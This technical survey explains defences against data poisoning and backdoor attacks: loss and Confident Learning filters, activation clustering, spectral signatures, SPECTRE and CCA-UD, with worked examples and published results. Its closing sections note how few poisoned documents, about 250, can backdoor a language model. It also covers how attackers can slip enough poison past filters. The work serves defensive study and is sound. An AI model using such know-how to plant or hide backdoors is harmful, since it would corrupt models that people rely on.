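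To choose the cutoff, Müller, Roschmann and Böttinger (2021) sort the samples by the probability the classifier gives their labels and cut where that probability rises most steeply. They then retrain the classifier on the remaining samples and repeat. Their paper, *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks*, tests the method on seven small datasets with 10% poison, against an attack that lowers overall accuracy. It compares the method with a neighbour check that used $k = 10$ and deleted samples instead of relabelling them.

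The loss filter's average error rates, 1.6% false positives and 2.2% false negatives, must be shares of the whole dataset. The same table gives a random filter only 9% false negatives, but discarding a tenth of the data at random would miss about 90% of the poison. In the measures used here, the loss filter removed about 78% of the poison and 1.8% of the clean data, while the neighbour check removed about 82% and 3.4%. The loss filter kept more clean data but missed slightly more poison, which does not support the claim that it improves on earlier defences by at least 50% on both error rates.

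Removing high-loss samples can be the wrong choice for a backdoor with a visible trigger. A sticker or a handclap gives the classifier an easy rule to learn, whereas FLIP's training images contain no trigger, so the classifier has to memorise their false labels one by one. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) bases its defence on the observation that the loss of samples with a trigger drops much faster than that of clean ones. Early in training, the defence holds the loss of ordinary samples near a fixed level, isolates the small share with the lowest loss, and later trains the model to unlearn them. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) lists several later methods that refine this way of separating samples.

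If the road-sign dataset contained hundreds of stickered stop signs, a classifier would probably fit sample 5 easily and sample 10 poorly. A filter that removes high-loss samples would then keep sample 5, which is poisoned, and delete sample 10, which is clean. The cluster vote doesn't depend on how easily a classifier learns the trigger, so it could still discard sample 5 if its vector stays among those of the stop signs.

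### Confident Learning

A classifier can memorise false labels it has trained on, so its own training loss may hide them. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, use held-out predictions instead. They split the data into four parts and predict each part with a model trained on the other three. The method then has three steps:

1. For each class $j$, compute a threshold $t_j$, the average probability that the held-out predictions give to class $j$ over the set $X_j$ of samples labelled $j$:

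$$t_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|} \sum_{x \in X_j} \hat{p}(j \mid x).$$

2. For each sample, find the classes whose predicted probability reaches their threshold, and take the most probable of these as its likely true class. If no class reaches its threshold, make no guess.
3. Count how many samples labelled $i$ appear to belong to class $j$, and remove those for which $i$ and $j$ differ.

Each class has its own threshold so that a class the model is always confident about does not absorb samples from the others. Suppose the thresholds are 0.8 for "stop" and 0.7 for "speed limit". If the model gives sample 5 a probability of 0.9 for "stop", the method removes it. If it gives sample 10 a probability of 0.6 for "speed limit" and 0.4 for "stop", neither reaches its threshold and the method keeps the sample. A cluster vote cannot leave a sample undecided in this way, because every sample belongs to a cluster.

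Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds every error if the predicted probabilities are close enough to their ideal values. The proof assumes that the chance of a false label depends only on a sample's true class. That is reasonable for tired annotators, who may confuse leopards with jaguars, but an attacker chooses particular samples. On frozen DINOv2 vectors, Dey and Islam found that the method had an average precision of 0.58 for truck-to-deer and 0.35 for dog-to-cat. This is about as good as the neighbour check but well below the trimmed class averages, and retrained classifiers also kept more of the backdoor.

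Held-out predictions offer little protection against a trigger, because the data used to train each model contains it too. In the main speech attack, each model would train on about 4,050 poisoned recordings, far more than the few dozen that Thebaud and colleagues found sufficient. It would probably label the held-out claps "left", matching their false labels.

### Four tests for tightly packed poison

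Beta poisoning, which Cinà and colleagues introduced in 2021, places poisoned samples where a cluster's majority vote is least reliable. The attacker blends several samples of one class into a new sample that looks as typical of that class as possible, then gives it another class's label. The attack aims to lower overall accuracy, so it uses no trigger. The blends form a tight group near the average of the class they imitate.

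Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025), in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, propose four tests:

- The *proximity* test flags a sample if its average distance to its nearest neighbours is below a threshold. It ignores labels.
- The *neighbourhood comparison* finds the majority label among the nearest 10% of the dataset and among the nearest 20%, and flags the sample if the two differ.
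- The *clustering* test takes the samples with the false label's class name, measures their distances to the average of the imitated class, groups these distances with k-means, and flags the group with the smallest ones.
- The *mean-distance* test uses the same distances but flags those below a threshold.

They tested each on two classes at a time, with 20% poison. The table gives precision, the share of flagged samples that were poisoned, followed by the share of poison removed:

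| Test | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proximity | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 96.6% |
| Neighbourhood comparison | 54.5%, 100% | 61.9%, 98.0% | 39.3%, 95.0% |
| Clustering | 100%, 100% | 95.2%, 100% | 100%, 98.3% |
| Mean distance | 98.3–100%, 98.3–100% across the three datasets | | |

The perfect scores come from favourable conditions. Gulciftci and Gursoy chose the parameters that gave the highest accuracy on data where they knew which samples were poisoned. The clustering and mean-distance tests also require knowing which class the attacker imitated. The neighbourhood comparison doesn't, but it flags many clean samples near the border between classes, where the majority label changes easily.

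On the road signs, the mean-distance test would catch sample 5, which lies 0.5 from the "stop" average, while every other sample labelled "speed limit" lies at least 3.6 away. The proximity test and the neighbourhood comparison would miss it because a single poisoned sample forms no tight group. A cluster vote is more likely to miss a tight group than a single sample. With a large $K$, Beta poison could fill its own clusters and pass the filter, but with one cluster per class, the genuine samples around it would probably outvote it.

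### Choosing between the methods

The cases in the last column of this table are inferred from how the methods work, because none of these studies tested a cluster vote alongside the other filters.

| Method | What it needs | Tuning parameter | Class shape it assumes | When a cluster vote would decide differently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour vote | Vectors and labels | $k$ | Any number of groups, each larger than the poison near it | Small, tight poison groups can win a cluster but lose a wide neighbour vote |
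| Neighbour relabelling | Vectors, labels and trusted data to choose $k$ | $k$ and $\eta$ | Same as the neighbour vote | It corrects or corrupts a label where the cluster vote deletes the sample |
| Trimmed class averages | Vectors and labels | Cutoff and share trimmed | One compact group per class | It may flag correct samples of a varied class, but catch poison that has won a small cluster |
| Training loss | A classifier trained on the suspect data | Cutoff | Any shape the classifier can learn | It tends to keep samples with an easily learned trigger |
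| Confident Learning | Held-out predictions and labels | Model and number of parts | Any shape the classifier can learn | It keeps samples about which the model is unsure |
| Proximity test | Vectors only | Distance threshold and number of neighbours | Clean samples more spread out than poison | It can catch a tight poison group that fills its own cluster, but misses isolated poison |
| Neighbourhood comparison | Vectors and labels | Number of neighbours | Poison in a small group inside a larger class | It flags clean samples near class borders |
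| Clustering and mean-distance tests | Vectors, labels and the imitated class | Distance threshold for the mean-distance test only | One compact group per class, with averages far apart | They can catch a tight poison group that fills its own cluster |

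## Splitting each class by its internal structure: activation clustering and spectral signatures

A filter can also search for poison inside one class at a time. It takes every sample labelled "speed limit", looks for a separate subgroup among their vectors or a direction in which the vectors are unusually spread out, and repeats the search for each other label. Activation clustering and spectral signatures, both from 2018, work this way. The cluster vote instead groups all the samples before looking at their labels.

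A cluster vote catches a stickered stop sign if its vector lies among those of other stop signs, while a within-class filter catches it if its vector lies anywhere apart from those of the genuine speed-limit signs. The within-class filter can therefore find poison that forms its own cluster, which a cluster vote would keep. It might also catch clean-label attacks, where there is no false label to outvote.

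However, clean classes also have subgroups. In the ten-photograph example, splitting each class in two isolates the stickered stop sign (sample 5) and the bleached one (sample 10), the same two photographs that the cluster vote discarded.

### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, start from the idea that a backdoored classifier reaches the same answer for different reasons. It recognises a genuine speed-limit sign by the features of speed-limit signs, but it assigns a stickered stop sign to that class because of the sticker. The values in the network's last hidden layer, its *activations*, should reflect this difference. The method has five steps:

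1. Train a classifier on the suspect data.
2. Run every training sample through it and record the last hidden layer's activations.
3. Separate the activations by class and reduce each sample's to ten numbers with independent component analysis, which looks for directions whose values are as statistically independent as possible.
4. Split each class into two clusters with k-means.
5. Decide whether one of the clusters is poison.

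The last step is necessary because k-means with $K = 2$ returns two clusters whether or not the class contains poison. Chen and colleagues propose three tests for this step.

*Exclusionary reclassification* trains a new classifier without the suspect cluster and uses it to classify that cluster. Let $l$ be the number of samples in the cluster that the new classifier assigns to their training label, and $p$ the number it assigns to the most common other class. The test treats the cluster as poison if $l/p < 1$. A classifier trained without the stickered stop signs should assign most of them to "stop", so the defender can also see which class the poison came from.

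The *relative size* test relies on k-means splitting a clean class roughly in half. For example, if the attacker can have poisoned at most 20% of a class, the defender flags any cluster that contains less than 20% of the class's samples.

The *silhouette score* measures how distinct the two clusters are. For a sample whose average distance is $a$ to the rest of its own cluster and $b$ to the other cluster, it is

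$$\frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}.$$

With $a = 1$ and $b = 4$ the score is 0.75, and with $a = 3$ and $b = 3.3$ it is 0.09. An average near zero means k-means has split a single group. Chen and colleagues suggest flagging the smaller cluster when the average exceeds a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15.

They compared the tests on poisoned and clean versions of the same classes, from handwritten digits (MNIST), American road signs (LISA) and film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes). Each cell below gives the poisoned version first:

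| Class | Reclassification score | Cluster sizes | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 0 | 0.01, 15.18 | 15/85%, 47/53% | 0.21, 0.08 |
| Digit 2 | 0.01, 8.35 | 15/85%, 43/57% | 0.10, 0.08 |
| Digits 7, 8 and 9 merged | 0.01, 23.74 | 15/85%, 30/70% | 0.15, 0.11 |
| Speed-limit signs | 0.13, 3.54 | 15/85%, 37/63% | 0.13, 0.11 |
| Warning signs | 0, 5.83 | 29/71%, 45/55% | 0.09, 0.09 |
| Negative reviews | 0.01, 315.5 | 9/91%, 44/56% | 0.30, 0.07 |

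Reclassification was the only test that worked on every class. The other two tests take less compute, but both failed on the warning signs, which had 30% poison from two source classes. The warning signs' clusters were about as unequal in size as those of the clean merged digits, so a size limit that caught them would also flag a clean class. Their silhouette score was the same with and without poison. Some of the reclassification figures are inconsistent. Chen and colleagues report that the new classifier labeled 100% of the clean warning signs correctly, but a score of 5.83 is possible only if it labeled at most 85% correctly. The gap between poisoned and clean classes is still large enough that the conclusion probably holds.

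### Early results and a faster repair

In Chen and colleagues' 2018 experiments, clustering activations separated poisoned from clean MNIST images with 99.97% accuracy when 10% of each class was poisoned, compared with 58.6% for clustering raw pixels. Activation clustering reached 100% accuracy on both the road signs, where the trigger was a sticky note on stop signs, and the reviews, where the attacker had added the word "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelled them negative. Merging several digits into one class, or drawing the poison from several classes, barely changed the results.

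These attacks were fairly easy to detect because the poison made up between 10% and 33% of the target class. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2023), in *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis*, note that k-means works poorly on clusters of very unequal size, so activation clustering performs poorly when the share of poison is small. Activation clustering also works poorly when poison forms the majority of a class, as in the main speech attack, because the size and silhouette tests would then mark the genuine samples as poison even if k-means separated the two groups perfectly.

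A defender can inspect the clusters before deleting anything. For images, Chen and colleagues averaged the pictures in each cluster, which made the sticky note on the stop signs visible. For the reviews, they used a topic model, which finds words that tend to occur together. Topics in the larger cluster of 4,798 reviews contained "bad" and "dull", while those in the smaller cluster of 479 contained "good", "fun" and the attacker's word.

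They also tested a quicker repair than deleting the poisoned samples and retraining. They relabeled the detected samples with their source class and continued training the backdoored network on those samples alone. On MNIST this took 14 epochs, compared with 80 for training from scratch on the full dataset. For a model trained with 33% poison, the repair reduced each class's test error, measured over poisoned and clean images, from 31–35% to at most 1.6%. A defender who relabels samples by cluster vote could try the same repair on an already trained model.

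### Spectral signatures

Activation clustering assumes that the poison forms a separate cluster. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, make the weaker assumption that it stretches the class in one direction. For each label, they take the vectors $R(x_i)$ from a late layer of a classifier trained on the suspect data and subtract their average $\hat{R}$. They then find the top singular vector $v$, the direction of length 1 along which the centred vectors vary most, and score each sample by its squared distance from the average in that direction:

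$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \hat{R}) \cdot v\big)^2.$$

For the five road signs labelled "speed limit", the average vector is (3.56, 1.56) and the direction of greatest variation is $v = (-0.63, 0.78)$:

| Sample | Centred vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 5, stop sign with sticker | (−2.06, 2.54) | 10.70 |
| 6, speed-limit sign | (0.44, −0.56) | 0.51 |
| 7, speed-limit sign | (0.74, −0.36) | 0.56 |
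| 8, speed-limit sign | (0.24, −0.86) | 0.67 |
| 9, speed-limit sign | (0.64, −0.76) | 0.99 |

Sample 5 stands out because it largely determines the direction of $v$. The bleached sample 10 stands out among the signs labelled "stop" for the same reason. It scores 6.9, and no other sign with that label scores above 1.

The defender has to supply an upper limit $\varepsilon$ on the number of poisoned samples. The filter then removes the $1.5\varepsilon$ highest-scoring samples from every class, because the defender doesn't know which class the attacker chose. With a limit of 250 on CIFAR-10, it removes 375 images from each of ten classes, or 3,750 in total. At least 3,500 of these are clean.

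Tran and colleagues also prove when the method must work. Suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of a class is poisoned, that the clean and poisoned averages differ by $\Delta$, and that neither group has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction. The poison adds a variance of

$$\varepsilon(1 - \varepsilon)\,\lVert \Delta \rVert^2$$

along the line between the averages. If this is large enough, the direction of greatest variation must lie close to that line. They show that the scores separate the two groups almost completely when

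$$\lVert \Delta \rVert^2 \geq \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

The guarantee requires the averages to be at least 7.7 standard deviations apart with 10% poison and at least 24.5 apart with 1%, so it gets weaker as the poison becomes rarer. The method can still work at shorter distances. Rare poison can be effective. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports attacks on code models that succeeded 100% of the time with a poisoning rate of 1%.

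On CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000, using a single pixel or a small shape as the trigger. In their main table, the filter removed all the poison in 9 of 16 runs. In the worst run, it left 57 of 250 poisoned images, but the retrained model assigned triggered images to the target class only 2.0% of the time, compared with 1.2% for a model trained on clean data. A similar number of poisoned examples was enough for the handclap attack to work, so how many a filter can safely miss depends on the attack.

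The filter also worked when cats and dogs were merged into a single "pets" class, which increases the natural variation within the class. It failed on raw pixels, where the trigger is too weak to stand out. A classifier strengthens the trigger's signal because the trigger helps it predict the attacker's label.

### Finding weaker signals with SPECTRE

*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) reports that the spectral filter fails on many attacks against the same dataset, because the direction of greatest variation may have nothing to do with the poison.

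Suppose a class has 5,000 clean images whose vectors have a standard deviation of 10 along direction A, which might reflect the background, and 1 along direction B. An attacker adds 125 images that lie 10 units away along B. By the formula above, these images raise the variance along B by about 2.4, to about 3.4, while the variance along A is 100. The spectral filter therefore scores the images along A, where poisoned and clean images look alike, and most of the images it removes are clean.

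SPECTRE first whitens the data so that the clean images vary equally in every direction. In the example, this divides the values along A by 10, which reduces their variance to 1, and leaves the values along B unchanged, with a variance of 3.4. B is now the direction of greatest variation. Clean images score about 1 on average along B, and poisoned images score about 100.

This requires the covariance of the clean images, which describes how much they vary in each direction, but the defender has only the mixture of clean and poisoned images. Whitening with the mixture's covariance would also shrink B's variance to 1 and erase the signal. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) argues formally that all directions are equivalent after ordinary whitening, so the filter finds the poisoned one only by chance. SPECTRE instead uses a *robust* estimate,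 which stays close to the clean covariance even when a small share of the data is corrupt. The guarantee for this estimate assumes that the clean vectors are normally distributed.

The separation that could let poison escape a cluster vote is what a within-class filter needs.

SPECTRE has three main steps:

1. Reduce the vectors to $k$ dimensions by keeping the directions with the most variation. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, each vector has 4,096 numbers and each class only 5,000 clean images, too few to estimate the full covariance reliably.
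2. Estimate the clean average and covariance robustly, and whiten all the vectors with them.
3. Score each whitened vector $h_i$ and remove the $1.5\varepsilon$ samples with the highest scores, where $\varepsilon$ is the assumed number of poisoned samples.

The score, called *quantum entropy* (QUE), is

$$\tau_i = \frac{h_i^\top Q\, h_i}{\operatorname{Tr}(Q)}, \qquad Q = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma - I)}{\lVert \tilde\Sigma \rVert_2 - 1}\right),$$

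where $\tilde\Sigma$ is the covariance of the whitened mixture, $I$ is the covariance that perfectly whitened clean data would have, and $\operatorname{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries. The formula gives more weight to directions with more unexplained variance. In the two-direction example, $\alpha = 4$ gives A a weight of 1 and B a weight of $e^4$, or about 55, so B contributes 98% of the total weight. With $\alpha = 0$ all directions count equally, while a very large $\alpha$ uses only the top one. Hayase and colleagues used $\alpha = 4$ throughout. Against an attack with 250 poisoned images and two alternative triggers, this left 30 in the data, compared with 69 for equal weights and 97 for the top direction alone.

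The choice of $k$ matters more, because the reduced vectors may miss the poisoned direction if $k$ is too small, and the robust estimate becomes unreliable if it is too large. Fixed values of 20 and 100 each failed almost completely on at least one attack. SPECTRE therefore tries many values, removes the suspects each time, whitens all the data using what remains, and keeps the value that gives the highest average score. Across the tested attacks, this removed 98.2% of the poison on average and 87.1% in the worst case. The same comparison across classes identified the target class in every attack that succeeded more than 33% of the time.

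The table gives attack success rates for pixel triggers and faint wave patterns. In the three-pixel attack, each poisoned training image contains only one of the pixels, which spreads the signal over several directions. The attacker uses all three at test time.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | No defence | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
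| One pixel | 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 0.1% |
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 0.0% |
| Three pixels | 500 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| One wave | 250 | 96.1% | 96.8% | 0.1% |
| Two waves | 125 | 88.1% | 86.8% | 0.0% |

Spectral signatures worked only in the first row. With 125 single-pixel images, filtering made the attack more successful because it removed clean images and left enough poisoned ones for the attack to work. Tran and colleagues had much better results with 250 images, but they used other classes and triggers, and they drew their conclusions mainly from runs in which the model had learned the backdoor well.

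SPECTRE also removed every poisoned image in nine tests of clean-label attacks, which used between 62 and 250 poisoned images. Spectral signatures removed all of them in two of these tests and at most one image in each of five others. A cluster vote would probably keep these images, since their labels match their contents.

Leaving out parts of SPECTRE shows how much the robust estimate contributes. In a three-pixel attack with 500 poisoned images, the filter removed 153 of them without whitening, 336 with ordinary whitening and 490 with robust whitening. In a two-wave attack with 125 poisoned images, it removed 0, 0 and 124, respectively. Ordinary whitening can therefore help, but not reliably.

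### What the filters cost against FLIP

The attacks in these tests all put a trigger in the training images, whereas FLIP changes only the labels. Hayase and Oh, who helped design both SPECTRE and FLIP, recommend SPECTRE as a defence against FLIP. In Dey and Islam's tests, using SPECTRE to remove 20% of every class cut the truck-to-deer attack's success rate from 99.7% to 0.97%.

They then measured how much data SPECTRE and the two older filters must delete to catch 90% of the false labels. Each filter used vectors from the poisoned classifier and removed the same share of every class. For comparison, the last row shows the result of checking frozen DINOv2 vectors against trimmed class averages.

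| Filter | Truck to deer: images deleted | Of these, clean | Dog to cat: clean images deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPECTRE | 10,000 | 8,555 | 90% not reached |
| Activation clustering | 10,000 | 8,630 | 23,617 |
| Spectral signatures | 12,500 | 11,145 | 90% not reached |
| Trimmed class averages | 1,419 | 69 | 2,082 |

On dog-to-cat, even when each method deleted half of every class, SPECTRE caught only 84.9% of the poison and spectral signatures only 76.4%. When SPECTRE deleted 20% of each class, the attack still succeeded 51.3% of the time.

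Most of this loss comes from not knowing the target class. If a filter removes 20% of every class, nine tenths of the deletions fall outside the target class. Ranking the whole dataset together doesn't solve the problem, because SPECTRE's scores are comparable only within a class. When Dey and Islam removed the 2,728 highest-scoring images overall on dog-to-cat, 2,372 of them came from classes other than "cat", and the filter caught only 23% of the poison. Removing the same number of images from "cat" alone would have caught about 81%.

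If the defender could give SPECTRE the target class, "cat", it would be roughly competitive with the class averages, catching 82.8% of the poison while also removing 1,739 clean images. SPECTRE's procedure for identifying the target class could supply it, but only if the procedure works as well on a label-only attack as it did on attacks with visible triggers. Knowing the target class would help less on truck-to-deer, where only 1,209 of the 1,500 false labels are "deer", so even deleting every image labeled "deer" would miss 19% of the poison.

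### Why a frozen encoder doesn't help

In Dey and Islam's tests, a frozen encoder improved the class-average and neighbour checks but made activation clustering much worse. Among the images labelled "cat" in the dog-to-cat attack, activation clustering's AUROC fell from 0.903 on the poisoned classifier's vectors to 0.122 on DINOv2's.

Dey and Islam explain this by what each network has learned. The poisoned classifier learned the backdoor, which created the separate group or stretched direction that within-class filters detect. DINOv2 never learned the backdoor, so its vectors for the relabelled dogs are ordinary dog vectors. Because dog and cat vectors overlap, k-means split the class nearly in half, into 47.7% and 52.3%.

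The AUROC suggests that this split does carry information about the poison, contrary to their conclusion. An uninformative split would score about 0.5, whereas 0.122 means the filter usually ranked clean images as more suspicious than poisoned ones. Reversing the ranking would give 0.878. K-means may have partly separated dogs from cats, with most of the poison in the slightly larger cluster, which the size test treats as clean. If so, the vectors contained useful information and the rule for choosing a cluster failed. Comparing each half with the other classes might have identified the dogs, but that would make the method similar to the class-average check.

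A defender therefore can't use the same vectors for every filter. A cluster vote needs vectors that keep a mislabelled dog among the dogs, while activation clustering and spectral signatures usually need vectors from a network that has learned to treat that dog differently. Running both types of filter means training a classifier on the suspect data as well as computing label-free vectors. It also relies on the attacker not having designed the poison to blend in with the target class in the classifier's vectors.

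### Later variants

Later methods mostly change how the filter divides a class or decides which part is poison. Guo and colleagues describe several:

- *Cluster Impurity* fits a mixture of normal distributions to each class, choosing the number of clusters from the data. It then blurs the images in each cluster and checks whether the classifier changes its answers. This can work even when poison outnumbers clean images, but only if blurring removes the trigger and the labels are false.
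- *SCAn*, introduced by Tang and colleagues in 2021, treats each vector as a class identity plus a variation that follows the same distribution in every class. It learns this distribution from clean data and tests whether a class looks like a mixture of two groups. It fails when the trigger differs from sample to sample.
- *Beatrix* also uses some clean data. It measures how far the relationships between a sample's features depart from those in clean samples of the same class. In tests by Guo and colleagues, it failed when the vectors had more than about 9,000 dimensions.

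Guo and colleagues' own method, CCA-UD, reduces each class's vectors to two dimensions and then clusters them with DBSCAN, a density-based algorithm, instead of k-means. DBSCAN counts how many samples lie within a fixed distance of each sample. Samples with enough neighbours form the core of a cluster, and overlapping neighbourhoods join into larger clusters. The number of clusters therefore depends on the data, and a small dense group can remain separate from a large one. CCA-UD treats samples outside every cluster as poison, although the chosen settings usually leave very few.

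To test a cluster, CCA-UD compares its average vector with the average of a few known clean samples of the same class. For cluster $k$ of class $i$, the difference is

$$\beta_i^k = \bar{r}_i^k - \bar{r}_i^{\text{clean}}.$$

It then adds $\beta_i^k$ to the vectors of clean samples from other classes, sets any negative values to zero, and checks how many samples the classifier now assigns to class $i$. If a cluster contains stickered signs, the difference should include the sticker's effect on the vector, and adding it to a yield sign's vector should make the classifier label the sign "speed limit". For a clean cluster, the difference should be small and change few classifications. The test doesn't depend on cluster size, so it could in principle handle the speech attack, where poison made up most of the "left" class.

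Guo and colleagues ran their main experiments on digits, traffic signs and clothing, with poison making up as much as 55% of a class. They report that CCA-UD always outperformed activation clustering, Cluster Impurity, SCAn and Beatrix. They counted only attacks that succeeded more than 90% of the time, so the results provide little evidence about weaker backdoors. CCA-UD also needs trusted samples of every class, which neither a cluster vote nor activation clustering requires.

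The speech filter by Mehlman and colleagues also splits each class in two, but it takes its vectors from an autoencoder trained without labels. Its success against the handclap trigger qualifies Dey and Islam's explanation. Poison can form a subgroup without the network learning the false labels if the trigger is audible in the training recordings and affects their vectors. FLIP puts no trigger in the training data, so a network trained without labels can separate the poisoned examples only by the difference between the source and target classes.

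## Weighing poison removed against clean data lost

Every filter described so far discards clean samples along with the poison. A defender has to decide whether removing the poison was worth losing the clean samples, usually without knowing how much poison the dataset contained, if any.

### How much of the discarded data is poison

Suppose an attacker has poisoned a share $\pi$ of the training set, and the filter removes a share $r$ of the poison and a share $f$ of the clean data. Measured against the whole dataset, the discarded samples include $\pi r$ of poison and $(1-\pi)f$ of clean data. The filter's precision, the poisoned share of what it discards, is therefore

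$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

The speech filter came close to $r = 0.99$ and $f = 0.055$ in its main test. With those rates and a dataset of 100,000 samples, the formula gives:

| Poison rate $\pi$ | Poisoned samples discarded | Clean samples discarded | Poisoned share of discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,900 | 4,950 | 67% |
| 1% | 990 | 5,445 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 5,495 | 2% |
| 0 | 0 | 5,500 | 0% |

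The filter removes the same share of poisoned samples and the same share of clean samples in every row. Its precision falls because there is less poison to remove, while the number of clean samples lost barely changes. At these rates, poison makes up most of the discarded samples only if the attacker has altered more than 5.3% of the dataset.

A defender who doesn't know whether an attack took place sees only the total. The filter discards 5,594 samples when 100 are poisoned and 5,500 when none are, so the total says almost nothing about a small attack. In principle, the defender could work backwards from the discarded share $D$:

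$$\pi = \frac{D - f}{r - f}.$$

But this requires knowing $f$ very precisely. An error of one percentage point in $f$ shifts the estimate by about 1.1 points, or roughly 1,070 samples. In the speech experiments, $f$ varied by more than one point between attacks. The defender therefore needs other evidence before accusing a data supplier.

Tools that look for ordinary labelling errors raise false alarms in the same way. Confident Learning flagged 4.6% of the examples in clean CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, according to *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026). When 19.7% of the labels were wrong, 76% of the flagged examples were mislabelled.

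### Why the retrained model is the test

The share of poison removed is a poor guide to whether the retrained model will still have a backdoor. In the speech experiments by Thebaud and colleagues, spectral signatures removed 70% of the poison, leaving about 1,600 poisoned recordings. The retrained model still assigned 99.51% of the triggered recordings to the target class, almost as many as with no filter. The filter also discarded 43% of the clean data, and accuracy fell from 86.9% to 70.8%.

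Dey and Islam compared five checks on equal terms. In FLIP's dog-to-cat attack, each check ranked the images using frozen DINOv2 vectors and deleted the 2,728 it found most suspicious. They then retrained the classifier with the same settings each time, so any large difference had to come from which images each check had chosen:

| Check | AUROC | Average precision | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
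|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour labels | 0.967 | 0.348 | 90.51% | 53.6% |
| Neighbour similarity | 0.971 | 0.424 | 90.72% | 56.9% |
| Class averages | 0.951 | 0.673 | 91.74% | 23.0% |
| Trimmed class averages | 0.951 | 0.727 | 92.04% | 25.7% |
| Confident Learning | 0.959 | 0.353 | 90.57% | 67.3% |

The neighbour-similarity check measures how similar an image is to neighbours with its own label and to neighbours with the best competing label. Without a filter, the attack succeeded 94.7% of the time. The lowest realistic success rate is about 6.1%, because a model trained on the true labels still classified that share of triggered dogs as cats.

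Confident Learning had a higher AUROC than the trimmed class averages (0.959 against 0.951), but the attack still worked 67.3% of the time after filtering with it, against 25.7% with the trimmed averages. The AUROC ranking was also wrong on the car-to-truck attack, where the scores were 0.961 and 0.959. Some of the smaller reversals in the table may be due to chance. In a separate set of three runs, attack success after filtering with the trimmed averages had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, about the size of the gap between the two class-average checks. The gap between Confident Learning and the trimmed averages is more than 40 points, which is far too large to be due to chance.

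AUROC is misleading here because it weights every poisoned-clean pair equally, while a filter deletes only the top-ranked samples. Suppose a dataset has 10 poisoned and 1,000 clean samples, and the defender deletes the 20 ranked most suspicious. Check A ranks eight poisoned samples first and the other two halfway down the clean ones. Its AUROC is $(8 \times 1 + 2 \times 0.5)/10 = 0.90$, and the defender removes eight of the ten poisoned samples. Check B ranks all ten poisoned samples just below the 50 most suspicious clean ones. Its AUROC is 0.95, but all 20 samples the defender deletes are clean.

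Average precision correctly favours the two class-average checks, but it can't replace retraining. The neighbour-label check and Confident Learning have almost the same average precision, yet their attack success rates differ by nearly 14 points.

Researchers who study ordinary labelling errors also judge filters by how well models trained on the filtered data perform. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) scores each detector by the test loss of the resulting classifier, because some examples affect the classifier more than others.

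### When catching more poison stops helping

Dey and Islam also tested two checks, each deleting 5% of the data, against an attacker who chose the false labels to evade one of them. The first check caught 45.0% of the false labels and the second caught 28.4%. Attack success after retraining was 22.2% with the first and 24.2% with the second, a difference too small to establish with three runs each. Deleting data lowered attack success by four to five points compared with using no filter. Dey and Islam conclude that, past some point, catching more poison stops reducing attack success.

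Their results on the three harder class pairs also fit this conclusion. The average precision of the trimmed class averages ranged from 0.727 to 0.789, while attack success after filtering stayed between 24.3% and 24.6%.

Both checks in the first comparison missed more than half of the false labels, so the comparison doesn't rule out a benefit from removing nearly all of them. In the speech attack, the backdoor worked as well with 1,600 poisoned recordings as with 5,407, and failed only when very few were left. Raising the share of poison removed from 28% to 45% may therefore change little, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% may determine whether the backdoor works.

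### How few surviving samples are enough

If a backdoor needs about $m$ poisoned samples and the attacker supplies $P$, the filter has to remove more than a fraction $1 - m/P$ of them. Assuming $m = 25$, it would have to remove more than about 99.5% of the 5,407 poisoned recordings in the speech attack, or more than 95% if the attacker supplied 500 samples.

An attacker who knows the filter's recall $r$ and needs $m$ poisoned samples to survive it can supply $m/(1-r)$ samples, which is 100 times as many when $r$ is 99%. The attacker may not be able to supply that many. But this calculation holds only if recall stays the same as the poison increases, and a cluster vote's recall falls sharply once false labels become the majority in enough clusters.

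Adding clean data may not help the defender either. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, each with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each document contained a trigger phrase followed by random text, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones trained on proportionally more clean text.

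With 250 documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. The attack failed with 100 documents. The number of poisoned samples also mattered much more than their share when the researchers fine-tuned existing models. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples made little difference to attack success.

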